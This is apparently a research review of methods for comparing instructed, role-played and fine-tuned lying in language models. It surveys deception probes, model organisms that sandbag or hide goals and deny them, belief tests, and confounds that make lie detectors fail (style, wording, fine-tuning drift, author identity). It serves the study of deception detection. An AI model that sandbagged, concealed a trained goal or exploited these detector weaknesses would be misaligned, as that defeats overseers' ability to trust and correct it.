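# Controls for comparing prompted, role-played and trained deception in language models

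## What differs between a prompted, a role-played and a trained lie

When a large language model gives a false answer, it often has the fact wrong. In other cases, it answers a plain question correctly but gives a false answer when ordered to, when playing a role or after further training. Research on deception in language models is about these other cases. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the model makes while believing it to be false. The definition does not require an intention to mislead anyone, but applying it does require a test of belief. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple one, which counts a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer to an ordinary question without pressure.

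### One false answer, four ways to get it

At least four induction methods (ways of making a model deceive) can make a model that has learned the correct answer respond to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with "The Eiffel Tower is in London."

The easiest way to get a model to lie is to tell it to. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 17 prompts such as "Lie when answering the following question" and gave them to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and to two smaller models. The models often lied, but not always.

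A role with a motive elicits deception less directly than an instruction to lie. Suppose the prompt, without mentioning lying, casts the model as a travel agent who earns a commission on London tours, and a customer who longs to see the Eiffel Tower asks where it is. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes experiments of this type, with a salesperson who wants to maximise commissions. Under such a prompt the model sometimes deceives and sometimes tells the truth, so researchers can compare deceptive and honest answers given in the same role. Honesty can conflict with the motive to sell. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a sales agent pitched a product with known limitations to a simulated buyer over three rounds of dialogue, and pushing the agent towards honesty generally reduced its sales.

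Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. Trainers show the model many questions paired with false answers and adjust the weights until it gives such answers without being told to lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues used short dialogues in which "Assistant 1" always told the truth and "Assistant 2" always lied. After training, the label "Assistant 2:" was enough to produce lies, even about questions that were not in the training data.

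Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but nobody writes out the false answer. The model tries answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game in which an ally or a rival asks the model for a secret bit, a 0 or a 1. With an ally, the truth scores +1 and a falsehood −1. With a rival, a falsehood scores +1.5 and the truth −2. If allies and rivals ask equally often, constant honesty averages −0.5 per question, constant lying +0.25, and lying only to rivals +1.25. A model that learned the Eiffel Tower lie under such a rule would tell only rivals that the tower is in London.

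A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study it. A lie-trained model is one fine-tuned on deceptive or false answers.

A graded comparison applies several of these methods, from a light prompt to heavy training, to the same base model and measures each in the same way. For example, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used prompts, worked examples and two kinds of fine-tuning to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, take on the characters of historical figures. In research on deception, such a comparison tests whether the different methods engage the same internal process. The four answers about the Eiffel Tower have identical wording, so the evidence has to come from inside the model.

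### The measuring instruments

For every token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a list of numbers at each layer, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Real lists have thousands of entries, but a toy example with activations (2, −1, 0.5) and weights (1, 0.5, −2) gives a score of 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the cutoff is 0, the probe classifies the text as a lie. Researchers fit the weights to examples they have already labelled.

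AUROC measures how well a probe's scores rank lies above honest answers. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the lie scores lower in almost every pair.

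Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, also depends on the cutoff. In the same toy example, a cutoff of 0.8 catches one lie in three and clears both honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. A cutoff of 0.3 catches every lie but clears only one honest answer, for 0.75. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the best-known deception probe, from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and found that the released code set the cutoff differently from the published description. Correcting this lowered the share of role-play lies caught from 96% to 73.2%.

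An adapter, usually a LoRA, is a small set of added weights that researchers train while the original ones stay fixed. Its rank sets its capacity. A rank-16 adapter adds about 131,000 weights to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million, an increase of less than 1%. KL divergence measures how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's, and is zero when they are identical. If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "London" 0.1, and a prompt or a training run shifts these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. If the two probabilities swap places, it is about 1.76.

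### Detectors built on ordered lies

Researchers usually build lie detectors from lies the model is told to tell, because each takes only one line of text to produce. People worry most about the lies a capable model tells, without instruction, to conceal a hidden aim it picked up in training. A detector validated on instructed lies will catch these only if the two kinds have something in common inside the model.

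Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a detector on the yes-or-no answers that GPT-3.5 gave to unrelated questions after lying on instruction. The detector also worked on models fine-tuned to lie and on lies told in a sales role, but they did not test it on lies that arise from reinforcement learning. Cooney and colleagues later found that detectors performed much worse on lies from 13 model organisms than on prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for an Apollo-style probe, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated-questions method, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?"

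Prompted, role-played and trained lies may not share a common process. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to run on separate special-purpose mechanisms. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found partial overlap in Llama-3.1-70B between lies the model was ordered to tell and lies that followed from an incentive alone. The directions in activation space that marked the two had a cosine of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and chance was 0.011. A probe trained on incentive-driven lies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on ordered lies, but training on ordered lies and testing on incentive-driven ones gave at most 0.918. Both conditions used prompts on an unchanged model, so the study did not test trained lies.

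### Seven things that change along with the method

Suppose a probe detects the Eiffel Tower lie with an AUROC of 0.95 when someone instructs the model to tell it and 0.60 when fine-tuning produces it. This gap would not establish that the fine-tuned model lies by a different process, because the two conditions differ in at least seven other respects, several of which could produce the gap on their own.

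| What changes | Ordered or role-played lie | Trained lie | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in context | An order or a role precedes the question | Often nothing does | Compare lies and honest answers that share an instruction |
| Weights | Those of the base model | Fine-tuning has moved them | Train an "honest twin" the same way on honest answers |
| Wording | An improvised falsehood, perhaps in character | The style of the training answers | Compare lies and honest answers with identical text |
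| Topic | Usually general knowledge | Often the model's own hidden behaviour | Put the same questions to every version |
| Who wrote the text | Sometimes the researcher | Usually the fine-tuned model | Let each model write its own replies; have the base model read them too |
| Lie rate | Varies, since models sometimes disobey | Can approach 100% | Compare only versions that lie equally often |
| Belief | Usually intact, though a role may alter it | Training may have replaced or bypassed it | Test whether the model still holds the true answer |

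The most obvious difference is that a prompted lie follows an instruction to deceive, and a probe may detect that instruction rather than the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard pair of prompts used to train many probes. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person, and the researcher then supplies the same factual sentence about blue whales as the reply to both. Neither reply is a lie, and only the instruction differs. Jayabahu tested a version in which the supplied replies stated no value, so none was false. A probe still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when test and training items shared episodes of the game, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both episodes and wordings were new. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise found probes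 that respond to a deceptive prompt whether or not the deception succeeds, and Apollo Research acknowledged that its own probe may fire partly on text that is merely related to deception. When a fine-tuned model lies without being instructed to, the signal such a probe relies on is absent, so the probe's score would fall even if the lying itself were the same.

Prompts can also differ in more than one way. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents ordered to lie relied more on omission and invented policies than agents that lied because of incentives. But the prompt that ordered the lies also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

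Training a lie into the weights carries the opposite risk, that of finding a signature of lying where there is none. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained an honest and a dishonest adapter for each of five models, and probes told their activations apart almost perfectly. But a control experiment showed that fine-tuning with an adapter changes the activations whatever the training data contain, and that probes detect this change, known as drift, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. A probe that compares an untouched model with a lie-trained one can therefore score near 1 on drift alone.

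Wording alone can separate lies from honest replies, without any look inside the model. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and sorting replies by whether they contained such a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916. The team then tested detectors built from role-played characters on only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. At the model's middle layer, the detectors' performance stayed within the range of random directions. Researchers who compare the travel agent's sales patter with a fine-tuned model's bare "London" could likewise mistake a difference in wording for a difference in deception.

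Al Zami and colleagues also had the base model read the transcripts that fine-tuned models had written. Both models process the same text, so if a detector separates lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it is responding to the state of that model.

Topic accounts for part of the drop that Cooney and colleagues reported. Their prompted lies were about trivia, while the questions to the model organisms were about the models' own hidden behaviour, such as whether a model secretly assumed that the user was a woman. The team made these organisms by prompt distillation, which trains a model to behave without a system prompt as it did with one, so they could repeat the test by giving the original prompt to a model without this training. On that test, the Apollo-style probe scored a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated-questions method 0.51, which means both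 were at chance even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so fine-tuning more likely explains its drop.

Jayabahu's game shows how an unequal lie rate can make trained and ordered deception look different. A probe for the true value of the secret bit, fitted on questions from allies and then applied to questions from rivals, had an AUROC of 0.000 on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned to lie from reward. On the same base model under an order to lie, it scored 0.985 to 0.998. However, the model under orders lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time and gave allies the right answer 90.2% of the time. In eight pairs from other model families, where both versions lied to every rival and told every ally the truth, the probe scored 0.000 on both. Jayabahu calls this a failure to reproduce the difference and does not claim that the two kinds of deception are equivalent.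 That seems right, because no matched pair was available for the Llama model that showed the difference.

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so comparing two lies requires knowing what the model believes in each case. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex without any sense that it is false. Roles raise a similar doubt. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, which suggests that the prompt had changed what it believed. In more theatrical scenarios, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always brought it back to its own identity. The travel agent might believe what it says or might only be playing a role, and a model fine-tuned to place the Eiffel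 Tower in London might now believe that the tower is there.

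## Checking that each condition contains a lie

A comparison of lies needs a lie in every condition. If the fine-tuned model believes what it says about the Eiffel Tower, its answer is an honest mistake, and a good lie detector should score it differently from a lie told on instruction.

Mislabelled answers can produce a large gap on their own. Suppose a probe separates real lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.95 and scores sincere false answers like honest ones. If 40% of the trained model's false answers are sincere, the probe's AUROC in the trained condition is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. It would fall to 0.60, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example, if about 78% of the false answers were sincere.

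### Error, sincere belief and reflex

A false answer isn't a lie if the model doesn't know the truth, has come to believe the falsehood, or is answering from a trained reflex that involves no belief.

Error is the easiest of these to rule out. Researchers ask the model the same question without any pressure to lie, a method called neutral elicitation. For their prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They sampled ten answers to each multiple-choice question and kept the question only if all ten gave the same letter. With four options, ten random guesses would agree about once in 262,000 attempts. The agreed answer can be wrong and still be what the model believes.

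The answer key can also be wrong. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark for lie detectors, includes multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. It counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under a harmless framing. Cooney and colleagues checked the underlying question set with a model that lacked safety refusals, which flagged about 30% of the questions as mislabelled, ambiguous or lacking a correct option. For Llama 3.3 70B, the checker's answer differed from the marked answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker also makes mistakes, but the team's spot checks suggested a similar rate of faulty questions.

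Neutral elicitation does not show what the model believes under pressure, which is a particular worry with roles. Gemini had been hard to talk out of claiming to be Qwen, and Smith and colleagues considered whether it was merely obeying its system prompt. When they changed the prompt to "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim after being told it could stop role-playing. The word "pretend" may itself give a model permission to stop, but the team also reports, more anecdotally, that obviously fictional or implausible identities did not persist as the plausible one did. They interpret this to mean that a believable prompt can change what a model believes, while an unbelievable one gets it to play a part.

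When a model is acting, it can be unclear whether a false statement is a lie. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, surrounded by descriptions of its rigid posture and unflinching gaze. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was in that situation. If a model knows it is role-playing, one could call everything it says false, including what an honest character says, or hold that fiction cannot be a lie. Researchers have to choose a rule before they label any answers in a role-played condition. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their role-play prompts may produce sincere belief, so they use their prompted lies mainly to compare detectors.

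Reflexes are mostly a problem for trained models. Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers if the user's name was Alice. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that this model had learned a response to a cue than that it wanted Alice to believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have a theory about what its owner will think, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching how the dog behaves when its owner is plainly sceptical would help to distinguish these explanations, and researchers can similarly vary a model's prompt.

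A model with such a reflex may still know the truth in other contexts. It might write "London" when Alice asks about the tower and "Paris" when Bob does. Some earlier studies would count the answer to Alice as a lie, because the model holds the true belief in some context. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. This rule is much harder to satisfy, but it is better for comparing internal processes, since a probe can only read what is active while the model gives the false answer.

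### Why training does not guarantee a belief

Smith and colleagues began their project hoping that fine-tuning would avoid these problems, because a researcher who trains a model decides what goes into it and might therefore know what it believes. They lost confidence in this after considering three things that training might achieve.

Fine-tuning might make models lie more often, but some researchers argue that ordinary supervised fine-tuning shapes "a model's actions, not beliefs". Suppose a model is trained to answer "London" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The training objective makes "London" more probable after the question. The model can meet it by recalling Paris and suppressing it, by changing its belief about where the tower is, or by associating "London" with the wording of the question. All three get the same training score, so a high rate of false answers cannot show which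 one the training produced.

Second, researchers might train a known belief into a model, which could then lie about it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train the model on many invented documents that treat some claim as true. Smith and colleagues cite experiments by Slocum and colleagues in which this only sometimes implanted the belief, and worked less well for implausible claims. The researcher therefore has to test whether the model holds the belief, using the same methods as for any other model.

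Third, training might teach a model to hide its lies. Models trained to lie often admit it when asked, which makes them poor stand-ins for a capable model that would conceal its lies. Training them to deny lying solves that problem but removes the researcher's most direct evidence that the model believed something other than what it said.

This argument leaves open whether trained models have the beliefs in question. Smith and colleagues allow that fine-tuning might sometimes instil a deceptive strategy rather than a reflex. Their standard is also stricter than the one used here, because they want examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief for some purpose, and a lie doesn't require such a purpose. Even under the looser standard, successful training is not evidence of belief, and each model organism needs its own test.

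### Belief tests on trained models

Cooney and colleagues looked for such tests in seven families of organisms with publicly available weights. They judged that none came with enough evidence of belief to support confident claims about lying.

For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the trained behaviour appeared. These families were models that underperform unless given a password, models built for a game about detecting deliberate underperformance, and AuditBench, a collection of models with 14 hidden behaviours. The game's developers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning underperforming on purpose.

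Three other families came with better evidence. One model gives hints about a secret word that it never says, another follows an encoded instruction while denying that it can decode it, and a third performs worse when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. Their developers kept the secret, or the phrases used in testing, out of the training data. This rules out simple memorisation, but a model could still learn a general response to a range of related phrases without representing the fact that it is underperforming.

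The seventh family, Gender Secret, had the strongest support. Each model assumes the user is a particular gender, male or female, and denies it when asked. The developers showed that this assumption also shaped answers to questions where gender mattered but wasn't directly mentioned.

Asking a model what it believes is unreliable, and more so for some base models than others. Cooney and colleagues put 160 questions about four hidden behaviours to Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many existing model organisms. Nobody had trained it in any of these behaviours, but it confessed to them 31 times. Two Qwen models confessed once and four times. A confession from a model organism built on Llama may therefore reflect a tendency to say yes.

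The team trained its own organisms from two Qwen reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Before training them by prompt distillation, the team discarded any prompted response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. In a typical example, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then writes the denial in its visible answer.

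This is more direct evidence than a false answer, but Cooney and colleagues had trained the models on the reasoning as well as the answers. A model can learn to write "I know the user is female" automatically, just as it can learn to write "London". The team acknowledges this and added tests on tasks outside the training data.

The case for such tasks depends on what counts as a belief. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing one predicts its behaviour. An observer can often guess an animal's desire (food, say) and work out its belief from its action. A language model's desires are uncertain, and a model that only chats has no actions apart from its statements. When two statements conflict, there is no other behaviour to show which one reflects the real belief. A task that depends on the belief without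 asking about it provides some of the missing evidence.

One of the held-out tasks was translation into French. To translate "I was very pleased with the trip", the model has to choose between a masculine and a feminine adjective. A model that believes its user is a woman should write "contente", even though nobody has mentioned gender. Cooney and colleagues obtained these results:

| Organism | Result on held-out tasks |
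|---|---|
| Original Gender Secret, female version | Assumed the wrong gender 23% of the time |
| Liars' Bench, male version | Assumed a male user 49% of the time |
| Cooney and colleagues, on Qwen 3.5 27B | Assumed the trained gender 60% of the time on average |
| Cooney and colleagues, on Qwen 3.6 27B | Assumed the trained gender 78% of the time on average |
| Cooney and colleagues, maths sandbagger | Reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of maths questions on average |

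Even a firm belief would not give 100%, since some of the questions have acceptable answers that don't involve gender. The 49% is hard to interpret because masculine forms are the default in French, so a model with no view about its user would often use them. The comparison also favored the newer organisms, because they are built on different base models and the team counted assumptions that appeared only in the reasoning, which the older organisms do not write. Still, 78% on unfamiliar tasks is hard to explain as an automatic response to questions about gender.

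### The disputed maths sandbagger

The highest figure in the table, 94%, is for a model organism that answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in other languages, and denies underperforming. The FIBS study, however, disputes whether these denials are lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a large collection of transcripts. Most of the falsehoods in them contradict something stated earlier or well known. They then questioned model organisms released by Cooney and colleagues about hidden goals. A denial counted as a lie if the organism had the goal and a monitor found that goal in its chain of thought. Denials of other organisms' goals counted as honest. Before applying the probe, the team removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

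On the maths sandbagger, the main probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.71). At a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 2% of honest denials, it caught 13 of 282 lies. It did much better on the other model organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe was working correctly and that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal in this context, and they give two pieces of evidence in an appendix.

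The first comes from an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. When asked whether the organism had responded truthfully, the oracle also did worse on the sandbagger than on any other organism. Its AUROC was still 0.80, and the sandbagger's tendency to answer "No" rather than "Yes" to the follow-up question gave 0.72. Both should have been near 0.5 if the organism had no relevant belief. But the lies and the honest denials answered questions on different topics, which could account for some of the separation. The oracle's result therefore shows that this organism is hard to read, but does not settle whether it had the relevant belief.

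For the second, the team placed an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation. The organism answered a maths problem wrongly before the team asked about its goal. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. The team interprets this to mean that the example made the model believe it had the goal.

There are other explanations for the higher score. The same change raised the score for all eight organisms in the study, including those on which the probe already did well, so a rise does not by itself indicate a missing belief. The example also adds a wrong answer that the later denial contradicts, and the probe learned to detect contradictions of this kind. The honest denials followed prompts on other subjects, such as AI safety. Because a wrong maths answer came before every lie and before none of the honest denials, the probe may have picked up on that earlier answer. A fairer control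 would keep the wrong maths answer and ask the organism about a goal it does not have.

The chain of thought is also hard to reconcile with the claim, because the monitor had found the hidden goal in the reasoning for all 282 lies. If 0.93 reflects the probe's performance on real lies, and denials without a belief score like honest ones, then a result of 0.63 implies that about 70% of these denials were not lies. That is possible only if the reasoning was largely recitation. One transcript gives some sign of this. Its reasoning contains the sentence "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions when asked in English", which closely follows the prompt that Cooney and colleagues used to create the training data. It also mentions the need to "reason explicitly" about the fact.

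However, the probe's input left out this reasoning, so its low score may reflect the model's state when rereading its denial, not when writing it. In a separate comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning in and dropped the follow-up question, and the probe still reached only about 0.70. By their definition, clear evidence in the context is enough to establish a belief, and here the context included the model's statement about its training. Either the probe missed real lies or the model did not treat that statement as a fact about itself. The team also speculates that this model's wording, "I am trained to", may have interfered with the probe, since other organisms write "I know". If so, the probe was missing real lies.

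Neither the appendix nor the 94% figure establishes whether the organism held the belief when it made the disputed denials. Cooney and colleagues measured the 94% on maths questions, where the organism had something to sandbag, but the denials come from conversations about the organism itself. A model could reliably plan a mistake whenever it sees an English maths problem, yet have no settled view of its own habits when it sees no such problem. The main evidence about its belief during the denials is the chain of thought, which may be a learned script.

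A better test would make the belief matter without posing a maths problem. For instance, a user could ask which language to use for tomorrow's maths questions. The prompt behind the training data also told the model to admit the sandbagging if someone asked about it in Spanish. If it does so, that would show that the information is available in conversations about the organism itself, though the admission too could be a trained response. Until someone runs such tests, a comparison should report the sandbagger's denials separately from better-verified lies.

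### The circularity of verifying a belief

The dispute is one case of a general problem. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that anyone who builds verified organisms can use only lies that some method can detect in some setting. The evaluation therefore excludes lies that no available test can detect. The problem gets worse if researchers treat a detector's failure to find a lie as evidence that there was none, because then no result could count against the detector.

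Verification can also favour a particular kind of detector. When the labels come from the chain of thought, a detector that reads the chain of thought has an advantage, as Cooney and colleagues point out about their own best result. Smith and colleagues add that such labels count a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't state the deception in its reasoning, so the evaluation can't distinguish a detector of deception in general from one that detects only stated deception. Removing the reasoning before the test, as the FIBS team did, reduces the advantage but doesn't restore the lies that the filter excluded.

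Researchers can limit this problem by establishing the belief in one setting and testing the detector in another, but the main kinds of evidence differ in how well they allow this. Neutral elicitation takes little effort and doesn't depend on any probe. It suits lies that the model was instructed to tell, because the researcher can remove the instruction. It is much less useful for a model fine-tuned to say "London", which may also say "London" under a neutral prompt. Researchers then have to question the base model and assume that the knowledge survived training, an assumption that Smith and colleagues dispute. Cooney and colleagues suggest starting the model's reply with a few neutral words, such as "The answer is", to draw out what it knows. They warn that a prompt containing part of the answer could change the belief it is supposed to measure, and that further training to undo the concealment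 could teach the model the belief again.

Held-out tasks can test a model's beliefs for ordered, role-played and trained lies alike. For example, a travel agent that says the Eiffel Tower is in London could plan a customer's walk from the tower to the Louvre, and its directions would be some evidence of where it thinks the tower is. Directions are harder to fake by reflex than a direct answer, but they show what the model believes during the planning task, which may differ from what it believes when it lies. Only the chain of thought gives evidence from the same response as the lie. Its value depends on whether the reasoning reflects what the model is computing, and training on written reasoning weakens that link. For trained lies, agreement between held-out tasks and the chain of thought is therefore stronger evidence than a high score on either. The gender organisms have some of this evidence,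 while the maths sandbagger's held-out results don't cover the situation in which it makes its denials.

A graded comparison also needs the same check in every condition. Suppose a chain-of-thought filter keeps 90 of 100 false answers in the ordered condition and 40 of 100 in the trained condition. The 60 trained answers it drops may include automatic responses, sincere errors and lies that the model told without writing down a reason. The 40 it keeps are the trained lies most like the ordered ones, since both come with an explicit plan to deceive. A probe that works equally well on the 90 and the 40 would therefore suggest a common process only for those lies. Researchers should report how many answers the filter removed in each condition and whether the result changes when they put those answers back.

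## Matching what the models say: wording, lie rates and behavioural equivalence

Even if belief tests show that the travel agent and the fine-tuned model are both lying about the Eiffel Tower, the travel agent may put its lie in a sales pitch while the fine-tuned model answers only "London". Many probes average a model's activations over every token of the reply, so the travel agent's average would mostly reflect text about hotels and tours.

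### How differences in output reach a probe

Length, hedging, stock phrases, topic and added detail can all change the activations a probe reads. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* measured the effect of style on Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe trained on plain answers from the largest, 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.993. When the model wrote in one of eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean or sarcastic, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, which is no better than chance.

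Kumar then trained a probe on plain answers plus four of the styles, and it scored 0.983 on the other four. This second experiment also used a different layer of the model, where a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Kumar concludes that varied training data largely solves the problem, but the added styles account for only about 0.06 of the recovery, and most of the rest seems to come from the change of layer. A role that makes a model speak in character could likewise make a probe fail at one layer and barely affect it at another, so a comparison should report results from several layers.

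Content can also mislead a probe. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Apollo Research's probes on replies that sound deceptive but the team labelled honest. In some, the model was sarcastic or playing a game of "wrong answers only". In others, it recited a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal, or translated one. The probes often raised false alarms. The game is debatable, because the model states things it believes to be false. Recital and translation are clearer examples of honest replies, because the model is not asserting the liar's words.

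Differences in lie rate distort a comparison when researchers label replies by condition without checking each one. Failed attempts to lie lower a probe's AUROC, as sincere false answers do, if the probe scores them like honest replies. A probe that reaches 0.95 on real lies would fall to 0.83 on a model that lies 73.5% of the time, as Jayabahu's did when instructed to lie. Each five-point drop in the lie rate lowers the AUROC by about 0.02.

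### Lies and honest denials in the same words

The strictest way to control wording is to compare identical replies. Al Zami and colleagues could do this because most of the lies and some of the honest answers in one Liars' Bench dataset are denials of knowledge. Before matching, the presence of a denial alone separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama 3.3 70B.

The team's main detectors were persona directions. To build one, they had the model play several deceptive and honest characters, each answering the same 30 questions. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the average for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a reply scores higher the further its activations lie along it. One direction used eight deceptive and seven honest characters from earlier work.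 Another used four characters who deny knowledge they have and six honest ones, and a third combined the two sets.

The direction built from knowledge-deniers mostly picked out denials, whether true or false. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. Its balanced accuracy was still 0.91 because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

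On the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the three persona directions had AUROCs of 0.715, 0.712 and 0.721. These are well above 0.5, but they don't show that the directions still detect lying, because all three fall within the range that random directions produce. The team scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions and called the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs the random band. Its upper edge was 0.733, so about one random direction in 40 scored higher than that.

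The edge is surprisingly high, since it would be near 0.58 if the 78 lies and 112 honest denials differed only by luck. The two groups must therefore differ inside the model in ways that many random directions pick up, such as the subjects of the questions. On the whole dataset, where wording varies too, the edge was 0.926. The combined persona direction scored 0.912 there, which would normally count as a strong result, but here too a random direction could score as high.

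The team then built a "knowledge direction" from questions the model can and cannot answer. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that a model of this size can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, about private, unrecorded details of real places. The researchers wrote the same denial into the model's reply after every question, so the wording of the reply could not have produced the direction. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The resulting direction scored 0.793 on the identical sentences, above the band, though the lower end of its 95% interval was 0.728. An ordinary probe trained on instructed honesty and deception was about as good at the same layer, at 0.779, so not every detector fails as the persona directions did.

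The results varied when the team repeated the test on three more models. Values above the band's upper edge are in bold.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Eight deceptive v seven honest characters | Knowledge-deniers v honest | Combined | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.721 | **0.793** | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 / 729 | **0.784** | 0.647 | **0.760** | **0.840** | 0.755 |
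| Qwen 2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 0.518 | **0.602** | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.484 | 0.530 | **0.624** | 0.585 | 0.622 |

On Mistral, which has by far the most replies, the direction from earlier work scored above the band, so wording does not always explain persona directions. The knowledge direction did well on Llama and Mistral, barely passed on Qwen and failed on Gemma. The Gemma sample has only 34 lies, and the replies share just their opening sentence. Al Zami and colleagues treat results within 0.01 of the band's edge as undecided, including those for the combined direction on Mistral and Gemma.

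Even when the replies are identical, the lies and honest denials answer different questions, because the model lies about questions it can answer and honestly denies knowing the answer to those it can't. The known and unanswerable questions used for the knowledge direction also differ in their text. A classifier that saw only the questions told the two kinds apart 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on a replacement set of matched pairs. The direction might therefore respond to the kind of question and not to the model's knowledge. The team accepts that the result is consistent with the direction reading knowledge but does not establish that it does.

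A stronger test would also hold the question fixed. Researchers could take a question the model can't answer on its own and place a short document before the question. One version of the document would contain the answer, and the other would have the same length and subject but leave the answer out. The same denial of knowing the answer would then be false with the first version and true with the second.

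### Detectors that recognise the author

Text also differs depending on which model wrote it. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (2026), studied sandbagging detectors that use only text, not the internals of the model under test. These detectors convert text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and classify it as deceptive or honest. They caught 89% of the deceptive text (95% interval 82% to 94%) in an evaluation that mixed text from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model.

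The detectors had learned to identify which model wrote the text. The team confirmed this by giving them honest text from two different models, which the detectors told apart with high accuracy.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a reply, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Among four open models, its accuracy was 96.3%. Asking these models for a single short paragraph lowered it only to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Shuffling the words in the replies made little difference, so word choice provides much of the signal.

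Their classifier distinguished a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from its instruction-trained version 96.8% of the time. When the replies came from a single model under different sampling settings, its accuracy was at most 59.6%, where chance was 50%. Further training can evidently change how a model writes far more than changing the sampling settings does. This matters for comparisons of prompted and trained lies where both versions come from one base model. A small adapter trained on short lies may change the writing less than full instruction training, so researchers have to measure the effect in each case.

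If a study takes its lies from the fine-tuned Eiffel Tower model and its honest replies from the original, a detector can score well by recognising the fine-tuned model's style. Each model should supply both lies and honest replies, so that researchers can compute an AUROC within each model and compare the two.

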